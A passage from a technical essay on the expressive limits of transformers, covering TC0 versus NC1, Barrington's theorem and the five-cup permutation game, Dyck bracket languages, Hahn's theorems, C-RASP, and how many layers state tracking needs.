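| S3 | 6 | S3, A3, identity | in TC0 |
| S4 | 24 | S4, A4, V4, identity | in TC0 |
| A4 × Z5 | 60 | A4 × Z5, V4, identity | in TC0 |
| A5 | 60 | A5, A5, A5, … | NC1-complete |
| S5 | 120 | S5, A5, A5, … | NC1-complete |

A4 × Z5 combines an even reshuffle of four cups with an independent five-position dial. It has as many elements as A5 and is also non-commutative, so neither the number of states nor the fact that order matters explains the last column.

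For five cups, the series stops shrinking at A5. Let (1 2 4) denote the move that sends the cup in position 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 4 and the one in 4 to 1. The commutator of (1 2 4) and (1 3 5) is (1 5 4), another three-cycle. Renumbering the positions shows that every three-cycle is a commutator of this kind, and three-cycles generate all even reshuffles, so the commutator subgroup of A5 is A5 itself. This construction needs five positions because the two cycles share only position 1. With four cups, any two three-cycles share at least two positions, and their commutator is either a double swap or the identity.

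Barrington proves that, for a solvable group with g elements, constant-depth circuits need only AND, OR and NOT gates plus gates that count modulo g. This requires less than the general counting that TC0 allows.

### Barrington's theorem

The series doesn't shrink for five cups, but this only shows that one method doesn't work on them. Barrington proved the much stronger result that lists of five-cup moves can carry out any computation in NC1.

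This contradicted a conjecture that Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul made in 1983. Barrington illustrates the problem with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed number of symbols and sees one square of a black-and-white tape at a time. It follows a long list of instructions such as "if the symbol is a and the square is black, change the symbol to b". Five symbols, which can stand for the positions of a single cup, are enough for the chimpanzee to find out whether most of the squares are black, and the list grows only polynomially with the length of the tape. The conjecture was appealing because the chimpanzee can't count, so it seems that no reasonably short list could work.

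In Barrington's construction, an instruction names one input bit and two reshuffles, one for each value of the bit. A program is a list of such instructions, and its result is the product of the reshuffles that the input selects. This product encodes a truth value using a fixed five-cycle σ, a move that sends the five cups around a single loop. A program computes a condition if its product is σ when the condition is true and e when it is false. For example, a single instruction computes the condition "bit 3 is 1" by applying σ if bit 3 is 1 and doing nothing otherwise.

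The choice of five-cycle doesn't matter. For any two five-cycles σ and τ, some reshuffle θ renumbers the positions so that τ = θσθ⁻¹. Putting θ before the program and θ⁻¹ after it changes a result of σ to τ and leaves a result of e unchanged. θ and θ⁻¹ can merge with existing instructions, so the program doesn't get longer.

Negation also adds no instructions, because σ⁻¹ can be merged into the last one. This changes a result of σ to e and a result of e to σ⁻¹, so the program now computes the negated condition with the five-cycle σ⁻¹.

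For AND, take a program P that yields σ if condition p is true and a program Q that yields τ if condition q is true. Then make versions P′ and Q′ that yield σ⁻¹ and τ⁻¹ instead, and run P, Q, P′, Q′ in that order. If p is false, P and P′ do nothing, and the remaining τ and τ⁻¹ cancel. If q is false, σ and σ⁻¹ cancel. If both are true, the result is the commutator στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹. The construction therefore needs two five-cycles whose commutator is again a five-cycle. Barrington uses σ = (1 2 3 4 5) and τ = (1 3 5 4 2), and following each cup through the four moves confirms that they work:

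| Start | After σ | After τ | After σ⁻¹ | After τ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

So the commutator sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 back to 1, which makes it (1 3 2 5 4), a single cycle through all five positions. OR can be built from AND and NOT, because "p or q" is the negation of "not p and not q".

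Each AND or OR gate thus combines two programs into one that contains two versions of each. If the programs for formulas of depth d − 1 have length at most 4^(d−1), those for depth d have length at most 4 · 4^(d−1) = 4^d. The formula ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0)) has depth 3 and becomes a list of 64 reshuffles. Circuits in NC1 have depth at most c log₂ n for some constant c, so their programs have length at most 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c), which is polynomial. A balanced formula with 1,024 inputs has depth 10 and becomes a list of about a million reshuffles. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, later reduced the program length for balanced formulas of size s from about s² to about s^1.81.

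With three cups, the construction fails after one level. The AND of two bits yields a turn, and since turns commute, the AND of two such results is always the identity, whatever the bits are. With four cups, it fails one level later. Barrington shows that three-cup programs with only two possible results can compute the AND of n bits, but their length must grow at least in proportion to 2^n. With five cups, the AND of 16 bits takes only 256 instructions.

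### From programs to completeness

For any fixed input, a program is a list of permutations, each of which depends on a single bit. The formula is false exactly when the product of these permutations is the identity, so any problem in NC1 can be reduced to the S5 word problem with very little computation. The S5 word problem is itself in NC1, because an associative scan merges the permutations in logarithmically many rounds and each merge needs a fixed number of gates. The problem is therefore complete for NC1.

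Barrington extends the proof to the word problem of every non-solvable group. In such a group, an element may have to be written as a product of several commutators instead of a single one, so the length bound for a group with g elements becomes (4g)^d, which is still polynomial when the circuit depth d is logarithmic. The theorem also has a uniform version, which matches the uniform TC0 bound on transformers.

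Several easier-looking versions of the game are just as hard. A five-cycle moves every cup, so for Barrington's lists it is enough to check whether cup A has returned to its starting position. Lists that contain only swaps of two cups are also hard, because any reshuffle of five cups takes at most four swaps. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can solve the whole problem by reading the list from left to right. Such machines recognise the regular languages, which are often regarded as the simplest languages. The blog Computational Complexity (2008) lists the NC1-completeness of regular languages among the consequences of Barrington's theorem.

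The difficulty isn't limited to contrived lists that encode formulas. Given any list g₁, …, gₙ, choose random reshuffles h₁, …, hₙ and replace the list by

g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, h₂⁻¹g₃h₃, …, hₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙhₙ.

Every element of the new list is uniformly random, and the new list's product is the old product followed by hₙ, which is easy to undo. So if a circuit is right on two thirds of random lists, we can use it to solve any list by randomizing the list many times in this way and taking the most common answer. The repetitions run in parallel and threshold gates can find the most common answer, so the whole circuit still has constant depth. If even non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1, then no fixed-depth transformer with log precision keeps an accuracy of two thirds on random lists at every length.

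### Chess moves, variables and coins

A reduction can show that a task is at least as hard as composing permutations in S5, even if it looks less like algebra. Merrill and colleagues use one for chess. The input is a board and a list of moves, each written only as the square a piece leaves and the square it enters. The task is to find the final board, ignoring draws.

To represent the five cups, Merrill and colleagues place a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black moves a8 to a7, c8 to c6, a7 to c7, c6 to a6, c7 to c8 and a6 to a8. On White's turns, a piece moves back and forth between a1 and b1. Each swap becomes a fixed sequence of twelve moves, so 1,000 swaps become 12,000 moves. At the end, the rook is on a8 exactly when the first object is back in the first place. According to Merrill and colleagues, the starting position can be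 reached in a real game, and all the moves are legal apart from the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. A board has finitely many possible states, so chess tracking is also in NC1 and therefore NC1-complete.

This argument depends on the notation, and a reduction for one format doesn't automatically cover another. In standard chess notation a rook move begins with R, so Black's last rook move shows where the rook is without the earlier moves. Notation that gives only the start and end squares leaves out which piece moved, so the reader has to work that out from the whole history.

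The same swaps can be written in Python. A program can start with a list x that contains a single 1 and four 0s, then swap entries with lines such as "x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]". The final position of the 1 is the answer to the one-cup version of the S5 problem, so predicting the output of such programs is also NC1-hard. Constant assignments such as "x[1] = 0" are different because they erase the earlier value, whereas a swap only moves it. If every line were a constant assignment, the final value of x[1] would depend only on the last line that writes to it, and a constant-depth circuit can find that line.

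Merrill and colleagues also present the problem as a short story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then pairs of them trade. The problem's complexity again depends on the phrasing, and they note that an existing benchmark about objects in boxes uses a format that is not NC1-complete.

Ran-Milo and colleagues use graph reachability to extend the hardness result to their task of following a chain of links. The shuffling game can be drawn as a graph with five points for each moment, where a link connects each position before a move to the position where its cup lands. These links form five separate chains, and the end of each chain is the final position of one cup.

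The structure of the updates therefore matters more than the subject of the text when testing a hypothesis about a model's mechanism. A story about five people who repeatedly swap rooms can be harder for a constant-depth circuit than a long program of ordinary assignments. A task that permutes only four objects gives no grounds for rejecting a constant-depth mechanism.

### Where TC0 ≠ NC1 stands in December 2026

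All of these exclusions depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. When Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (version of 1 July 2026) still calls superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits a central open problem. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (18 November 2026) relies on the conjecture to exclude the room-swap task.

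To separate TC0 from NC1, a proof would have to show that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits of any constant depth. Many lower-bound proofs use a property that most functions have, that a computer can test quickly from a function's full table of values, and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich showed that such a "natural proof" against TC0 would give a test that distinguishes random functions from the pseudorandom ones that TC0 circuits can compute. Cryptographers have good candidates for pseudorandom functions in TC0, such as one by Naor and Reingold. If these are secure, separating TC0 from NC1 requires a different kind of proof.

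AI systems have recently proved lower bounds that seemed out of reach, which raises the question of whether one of them settles the matter. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Both proofs concern the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term is added. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) addition and multiplication gates, where Ω hides a constant factor. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial.

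These bounds apply to algebraic circuits, which must build a polynomial from sums and products. A Boolean circuit works on bits and may use methods that have no algebraic equivalent of this kind. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the theorem implies no separation of Boolean classes. The Boolean counterpart would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² can't count the solutions of NP problems. Even that wouldn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because it compares a very large class with circuits already deeper than those of NC1, and it could be true even if every NC1 circuit had a constant-depth equivalent.

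The other candidate comes from an OpenAI paper of 24 November 2026 about the speed of matrix multiplication. The paper also proves a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extends the bound to ordinary Boolean circuits, with a proof checked in Lean. For n input bits, circuits with two-input gates need on the order of n(log n)^η gates, where η is an unspecified positive number. New Scientist reported on 4 December that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams had noticed the significance of this step. Relaying that report, Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that all previous bounds for problems of this kind had been linear.

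This is a breakthrough for circuit theory, but it bounds circuit size, while the difference between TC0 and NC1 is about depth. Element distinctness is in TC0, and even in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs of items at once and combine the results in a fixed number of levels. The same audit includes an explicit circuit with at most 4n² gates, and TC0 allows any polynomial number. The S5 word problem has circuits of linear size, since combining n moves takes only n − 1 merges, so no bound on size alone can show that it is hard. To separate TC0 from NC1, a proof has to show that constant-depth threshold circuits need more than polynomially many gates to combine those moves.

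The Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, was also widely believed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Barrington's theorem overturned a plausible conjecture about what a very limited device could compute. If uniform TC0 and uniform NC1 turned out to be equal, constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the five-cup game at every length, and a fixed-depth transformer with enough padding could play it without error.

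## Nested brackets, formulas and unbounded depth

Checking nested brackets is inside TC0, although it can require unlimited memory, while tracking the 120 possible arrangements of five cups is probably beyond it. Many people would expect the opposite, because the textbook way to check a string such as "([])" uses a stack, a pile that receives each opening bracket and loses its top item at each closing one. The stack can grow without limit, and it changes at every symbol. A network with a fixed number of layers can't make a thousand changes one after another, so it seems unable to check a thousand brackets.

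This expectation comes from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the memory that a left-to-right reader needs. Regular languages need a fixed number of states, while context-free languages, the standard model of nested syntax, need a stack. But Strobl and colleagues show that circuit classes do not follow this ranking. Circuit depth reflects how many steps must happen in sequence, and that number can be small even when a left-to-right reader would need a lot of memory.

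### Matching brackets by counting

The language Dyck-k contains the correctly nested strings with k types of bracket. To check a string without a stack, let d(i) be the number of opening brackets up to position i minus the number of closing ones, whatever their types. The level of an opening bracket at position i is d(i), and the level of a closing bracket is d(i) + 1, the depth just before it. A string is in Dyck-k if it meets two conditions:

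1. d(i) is never negative, and it is 0 at the end.
2. Each closing bracket has the same type as the latest earlier opening bracket at its level.

The latest opening bracket at a given level is the right one to compare because another can open at that level only after the previous one has closed.

The strings "([])" and "([)]" have the same depths, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so both meet the first condition. They differ in the second:

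| String | Closing bracket | Position | Level | Latest opening at that level | Same type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ([]) | ] | 3 | 2 | [ in position 2 | yes |
| ([]) | ) | 4 | 1 | ( in position 1 | yes |
| ([)] | ) | 3 | 2 | [ in position 2 | no |
| ([)] | ] | 4 | 1 | ( in position 1 | no |

A threshold circuit can compute d(i) for every position at once. For each pair of positions j < i, a few more gates check that j holds an opening bracket, i holds a closing one, and their levels match. An AND gate then checks that no opening bracket between them has the same level. A string of 1,000 brackets has about half a million pairs, but the circuit checks them in parallel, so its depth stays constant however deep the nesting goes.

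An ordinary transformer can recognise Dyck-k without padding, though other problems in TC0 can be too hard for it. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, credit Hayakawa and Sato's *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) with showing that fixed-depth transformers with log precision can recognise Dyck-k for any k.

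### Formulas and the hardest context-free languages

A Boolean formula such as ((1 OR 0) AND (1 OR 1)) AND (0 OR 1) also has nested brackets, but Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is complete for NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision evaluates all formulas correctly.

Jerad and colleagues give a construction that separates the easy part of this task from the hard part. They write the formula in postfix notation, with each operator after its two operands, so the example becomes 1 0 OR 1 1 OR AND 0 1 OR AND. A fixed number of layers can then find the two operands of every operator, a matching problem much like the one for brackets. Computing the values takes longer, because the last AND depends on the result of the first, which depends on the results of two of the ORs. As in a circuit, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the formula's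 length, and Rytter's method achieves this even for lopsided formulas.

In Dyck-k, once the circuit has matched two brackets, it can read both types from the input and compare them. In formula evaluation, an operand can itself be a formula, and its value is then not in the input, so the network has to compute it from smaller parts.

Deep nesting alone doesn't make a formula harder to evaluate. The formula (((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 1) OR 0 nests only to the left, so each step combines the value so far with one new bit. "AND 0" forces the result to 0 and "OR 1" forces it to 1, while "AND 1" and "OR 0" leave it unchanged. The answer depends only on the last step that forces a value, here "OR 1", and a constant-depth circuit can find that step even when such a formula has 1,024 bits and is 1,023 levels deep. A balanced formula with 1,024 bits is only ten levels deep, but balanced formulas are the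 hard case, because any NC1 circuit becomes a formula of logarithmic depth if every gate is copied wherever its output is used.

Some context-free languages are at least as hard. The class LOGCFL contains every problem that reduces to a context-free language using logarithmic memory. It includes all of NC1, and some context-free languages are complete for it. Sheila Greibach described one in 1973. Its strings consist of blocks, each of which offers several short pieces of bracket string. A string belongs to the language if one piece from each block can be chosen to form a correctly nested string. With two options in each of 50 blocks, there are 2^50 combinations. Counting is enough to check any one of them, but the choice in one block affects which choices work in others, so a recogniser has to work out which short stretches can be completed, then which longer ones, and so on.

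Every context-free language can be built from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that also belong to some regular language, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. This is one reason theorists study Dyck languages so much. But the replacement can hide which bracket a symbol stands for, so the easy test for Dyck-k doesn't work for every context-free language.

Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can recognise strings of length N from any context-free language if it repeats a block of layers on the order of log N times and has on the order of N^6 blank padding tokens. For a string of 100 symbols, N^6 is 10^12. If no string has more than one parse, N^3 padding tokens and about (log N)² repetitions are enough. The task is harder when the grammar is part of the input, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that it is then among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time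 if the grammar may contain rules that produce the empty string.

In training experiments, the boundary between Dyck-2 and formula evaluation is much less clear. Jerad and colleagues report the best accuracy over five runs:

| Task | Fixed depth | Layers repeated about log N times |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 83% | 84% |
| Formulas, ordinary notation | 80% | 78% |
| Formulas, postfix notation | 67% | 75% |

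The extra rounds helped with postfix formulas, as the theory suggests, but not with formulas in ordinary notation. The fixed-depth network did almost as well on ordinary formulas as on Dyck-2, even though only Dyck-2 is known to be in TC0. At these lengths, accuracy alone would be a poor way to tell which task a fixed-depth network can solve exactly.

### What Hahn proved about brackets and parity

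In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2020) proved that transformers with hard attention, where each head reads a single position, can recognise neither parity nor Dyck-2. The result covers even Dyck-1, which has one type of bracket. People sometimes cite this early theorem as proof that transformers can't handle nested brackets.

Hahn fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of the first layer's heads. Each head then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, and the first layer can be merged into the inputs of the second. Repeating this for every layer leaves a network whose output depends on at most c symbols, where c does not grow with the input length. Such a network cannot compute parity, because flipping any other bit changes the right answer but not the output.

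In a 1,000-symbol Dyck-1 string, Hahn first sets the first 200 symbols to "(" and the last 200 to ")". Fixing about another 100 to capture the attention heads leaves roughly 500 free. The free symbols can make the string balanced or unbalanced whatever the fixed symbols are, but for long enough strings the network's output depends on only a small fraction of the free ones.

The same argument doesn't work for strings of n a's followed by n b's, although a left-to-right reader also needs unlimited memory to recognize this language. A single a in the second half rules a string out, and a hard-attention head can look for one. So the obstacle for hard attention is a language's sensitivity to many symbols at once. A hard-attention head can't count, and Hao, Angluin and Frank confirm in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) that Dyck-1 lies outside AC0.

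Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which averages over all positions and can count. Changing one symbol of an input of length n changes the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. On long inputs, the network therefore can't assign very different probabilities to two strings that differ in one symbol. Cross-entropy penalizes the network for giving the right answer a low probability. When the network predicts the next symbol of a parity string, its cross-entropy approaches the level of guessing. For Dyck-2, the cross-entropy stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount, because the network can't be confident about which type of bracket should close next.

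This limits confidence but not accuracy. If the output is 0.001 for strings in the language and −0.001 for all others, checking whether it is positive classifies every string correctly. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a soft-attention transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, though trained networks have great difficulty learning parity. They also used layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, to bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

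Hahn explained that a stronger result for soft attention was out of reach because a proof that soft-attention transformers can't evaluate Boolean formulas exactly would separate a class of threshold circuits from NC1, which is a famous open problem. For Dyck-2, Hayakawa and Sato's construction rules out any such impossibility proof for log-precision transformers. Hahn's theorem is therefore not a valid reason to reject a bracket-matching mechanism in an ordinary softmax network.

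### Brackets with limited nesting

Hahn suggested that natural language might be simpler than the formal languages linguists use to model it. In response, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that Dyck-(k, D), in which brackets nest at most D deep, is a better model of natural language than brackets with unlimited nesting. They built a hard-attention network that recognises Dyck-(k, D) with D + 1 layers, and a soft-attention network that generates it with only two.

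*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains a hard-attention construction step by step for one bracket type and depth 2. In "(()())", the first layer compares each bracket with its immediate neighbours and cancels the two inner pairs. The next layer compares each remaining bracket with its nearest uncancelled neighbour and cancels the outer pair. A final check confirms that nothing is left. Each layer removes one level of nesting, however many pairs that level contains. The language needs only finitely many states to recognise and is star-free, so it lies in AC0, well below the TC0 bound.

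The number of layers can still matter. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer needs a width that grows in proportion to the input length to recognise Dyck-2 with bounded depth. An interpreter could therefore reject a one-layer account of this task even though it is in AC0.

### C-RASP, a language of counting

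The TC0 bound allows much more than trained transformers manage, so theorists have looked for a smaller class that matches them better. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) defined C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into transformers. For every position i, a program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers. It can check which symbol is at i, combine true-or-false values with AND and NOT, and add, subtract and compare numbers. It can gather information from elsewhere in the input only by counting the positions up to i where some condition holds.

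Dyck-1 takes just a few such steps. Here is the program on "())(":

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of "yes" answers so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program accepts a string if, at the end, the first two counts are equal and the last count is 0. Here the first two are equal, but the last is 1, so the program rejects the string.

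An attention head implements a count by giving equal weight to all positions up to i and to a marker at the start, which yields the count divided by i + 1. Both sides of a comparison have the same divisor, so the network can compare them without undoing the division.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) uses a communication argument to prove that C-RASP can't express Dyck-k for two or more types of bracket. Suppose Alice has the first half of a string and Bob has the second half, and Bob must decide whether the whole string belongs to the language. For any language in C-RASP, Alice only needs to send a number of bits proportional to log n, because she mainly has to report counts. But if she holds 100 opening brackets of two types, there are 2^100 possible sequences, and each requires a different ending, so she needs to send 100 bits. The test for Dyck-k described earlier compares the levels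 of two positions, whereas every condition in C-RASP concerns one position at a time.

| Language | Condition on the string | In TC0? | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | one type, any depth | yes | yes |
| Dyck-k, k at least 2 | several types, any depth | yes | no |
| Dyck-(k, D) | several types, at most D deep | yes | yes |
| Shuffle-Dyck-k | each type balanced on its own | yes | yes |

The string "([)]" belongs to Shuffle-Dyck-2 because each bracket type is balanced when the other is ignored. The result for Dyck-(k, D) comes from *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026).

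### One more layer, one more block

In C-RASP, a count can depend on a condition that itself contains a count. The depth of a program is the greatest number of counts nested in this way, so the Dyck-1 program has depth 2. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that programs of depth k recognise exactly the same languages as a certain kind of transformer with k layers. These transformers have no position encodings, and they round to a fixed number of bits except inside the attention sums, so attention weights don't vanish on long inputs. They also round down, which keeps an average slightly below zero from becoming zero.

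Yang and colleagues then showed that each additional layer lets a network of this kind recognise more languages. Let L_k be the set of strings with k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so "aabbba" is in L_3. Such a network can recognise L_(k+1) with k + 1 layers, but not with k.

The proof represents a string as a path on a grid that moves right for each a and up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. There are only finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a big rectangle that none of them crosses. Every innermost comparison has a constant answer inside that rectangle. Yang and colleagues fix the start and end of the string so that only the part inside the rectangle can vary, which removes one level of counting. Repeating this leaves a program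 of depth 1, which can't detect the order of symbols in the part that varies. But swapping a block of b's with a block of a's there changes the number of blocks from k + 1 to k + 3, so the program must get one of the two strings wrong.

They tested this on a slightly easier task, predicting which symbols may come next in a string from L_k. For this task, the theory predicts that k layers are enough for L_(k+2) but not for L_(k+3). They trained transformers on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400, counting a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

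| Layers | Hardest language predicted to be possible | Accuracy | Next language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L_3 | 100% | L_4 | 22% |
| 2 | L_4 | 100% | L_5 | 51% |
| 3 | L_5 | 100% | L_6 | 37% |
| 5 | L_7 | 100% | L_8 | 75% |
| 8 | L_10 | 96% | L_11 | 31% |

The match is impressive but imperfect, since a ten-layer network reached only 62% on L_12. The TC0 bound predicts none of this, because every L_k is in AC0.

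### How well C-RASP predicts training

C-RASP has been most useful for predicting whether a network trained on short strings will also work on longer ones. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points to tasks that are all in TC0 but differ widely in how well networks handle longer strings, in line with a version of C-RASP that includes positions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for regular languages. After training on strings of up to 200 symbols, networks stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 if the language was in C-RASP, and became steadily less accurate if it wasn't.

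Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the results of training small transformers. C-RASP correctly predicted whether a transformer would learn a task at the lengths it was trained on in 16 of 19 cases, against 10 for TC0. For generalisation to longer inputs, C-RASP's predictions were correct in 13 of 16 cases, against 8 for TC0.

C-RASP's predictions for brackets had mixed success. Transformers trained on up to 32 symbols had to reach 90% accuracy at every tested length up to 256. None did so for Dyck-2 with unlimited depth, as C-RASP predicts. For Dyck-1, only one run succeeded, out of five runs in one of 27 configurations. With nesting limited to four levels, C-RASP predicts success for both languages, but all the networks failed. Yao and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy on longer inputs for limited nesting, so the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the training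 set-up and on how far the test lengths exceed the training lengths.

C-RASP also leaves out a basic ability of attention, looking up a position by its content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a lookup task with keys of m bits, a C-RASP program must have size at least about 2^m/m, while a single softmax head needs only a width proportional to m. Some of their trained transformers learned a simple lookup task outside C-RASP and generalised to longer inputs. There is also a practical difficulty, since *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that for C-RASP programs of depth 2, no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be to guarantee success on longer ones. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes C-RASP as the most predictive framework available.

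If a task is outside C-RASP, we have reason to doubt that a trained network has learned it for all lengths, but the network may still be able to carry it out. For example, Dyck-2 is outside C-RASP, but a fixed-depth transformer with log precision can recognise it.

### Bracket mechanisms in trained networks

A language model might close brackets by counting the depth at each position and then attending to the latest opening bracket at the same level. The TC0 bound does not rule this out, since the procedure takes a fixed number of parallel steps at any length. Some evidence also suggests that trained networks look back in this way. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) found attention on the correct earlier bracket in networks trained on Dyck languages, although attention patterns on this task can mislead. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads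 via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a group of heads that recognises nested brackets in a transformer trained on ordinary text, but leaves open whether these heads use any of the known constructions.

The TC0 bound also can't rule out the hypothesis that the network keeps a stack and updates it symbol by symbol, because Dyck-k is in TC0. To rule it out, we have to count serial steps. If each update depends on the previous one and takes at least one layer, a 24-layer network can make at most 24 updates in one pass, far too few for a string of 1,000 brackets.

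Finding the contents of a stack inside the network wouldn't answer this objection. After position i, the top item is the latest opening bracket whose level equals d(i), and the item below it is the latest one at level d(i) − 1. A network can compute every item in the stack in parallel for every position. A probe could therefore read the correct stack after each symbol even if the network never added items to a stack or removed them.

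The TC0 bound applies if the researcher claims that the same network evaluates Boolean formulas of every shape and length in a single pass. Matching the brackets is still easy, but the bound rules out computing all the formulas' values unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

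## How many layers a sequence of a given length needs

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to play the five-cup game at every length. This result does not give the length at which a network with 12 or 32 layers must fail. Real networks have a fixed depth and a maximum context, so to judge a claim about how one handles 100 moves, we have to count the steps that must happen one after another. That count depends on how the network groups the moves.

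### Eight moves in three rounds

Take eight swaps of five cups: positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 4 again. Five digits are enough to write down any reshuffle, namely the new positions of the cups that stood in positions 1 to 5. The first swap is 32145 and the second is 12543. An associative scan merges neighbours in pairs until one reshuffle is left:

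| Stage | Reshuffles, in order |
|---|---|
| Start | 32145, 12543, 14325, 21345, 12354, 13245, 52341, 14325 |
| After round 1 | 52143, 24315, 13254, 54321 |
| After round 2 | 54213, 53412 |
| After round 3 | 21354 |

In the first pair, the cup in position 1 moves to 3 and then to 5, so the merged reshuffle starts with a 5. The last entry, 21354, puts cup A in position 2 and cup B in position 1, and the full row is BACED. Applying the swaps one at a time gives the same row.

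The scan can merge the second half of the list into 53412 without using the row after the fourth swap, because composition is associative. The scan's intermediate results describe what a series of moves does to any row, whereas sequential simulation keeps only the current row.

One attention layer can carry out one round. Each position starts with its own move. In round 1, a head at position i copies the reshuffle held at position i − 1, and the feed-forward network composes it with the one at i. The head reads from position i − 2 in round 2 and from i − 4 in round 3. For example, position 8 covers moves 7 to 8 after the first round, moves 5 to 8 after reading from position 6, and all eight after reading from position 4. A position with nothing that far back keeps its current product. After three rounds, every position holds the product of all moves up to that point, so the network can output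 every intermediate row. This takes 17 merges instead of 7, but all merges in a round happen at the same time. The feed-forward network only has to compute the correct product for each of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of reshuffles.

| Moves | Steps in sequential simulation | Rounds in a scan | Rounds of counting for a solvable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | fixed |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | the same |
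| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | the same |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 17 | the same |

A network could handle 100 moves in fewer than seven rounds if each layer merged more than two reshuffles at a time. Merging four at a time would take four rounds, and merging ten at a time would take two. Larger groups require wider layers, because a table of all products of four reshuffles has about 207 million entries, and a table for ten has about 6 × 10^20. So a network with only five layers might still handle 100 moves if it were wide enough to merge larger groups.

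### Shortcuts for finite-state machines

The scan also works for updates that can't be undone. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines with a finite set Q of states, in which each input symbol changes the state by a fixed rule. The network has to output the state after each of T symbols. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they proved four theorems about when shortcuts exist:

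| Machine | Depth of the transformer |
|---|---|
| Any finite-state machine | proportional to log T |
| Solvable machine | at most on the order of \|Q\|² log \|Q\|, whatever T is |
| Walk on a line with a wall at each end | 2, whatever T and the length of the line are |
| Non-solvable machine | no constant depth, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The first theorem uses a scan in which the layers compose arbitrary functions from states to states, not just reshuffles, so several states can be sent to the same one. The vectors grow in proportion to |Q| and the feed-forward layers in proportion to |Q|².

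The second theorem uses a 1965 result by Krohn and Rhodes that every finite-state machine can be broken into a chain of simpler ones. In a solvable machine, each part is either a counter that works modulo some number or a memory unit that a symbol can reset. One transformer layer can imitate a counter by spreading its attention evenly to count the relevant symbols, or a memory unit by attending to the most recent reset. The length of the chain depends only on the machine.

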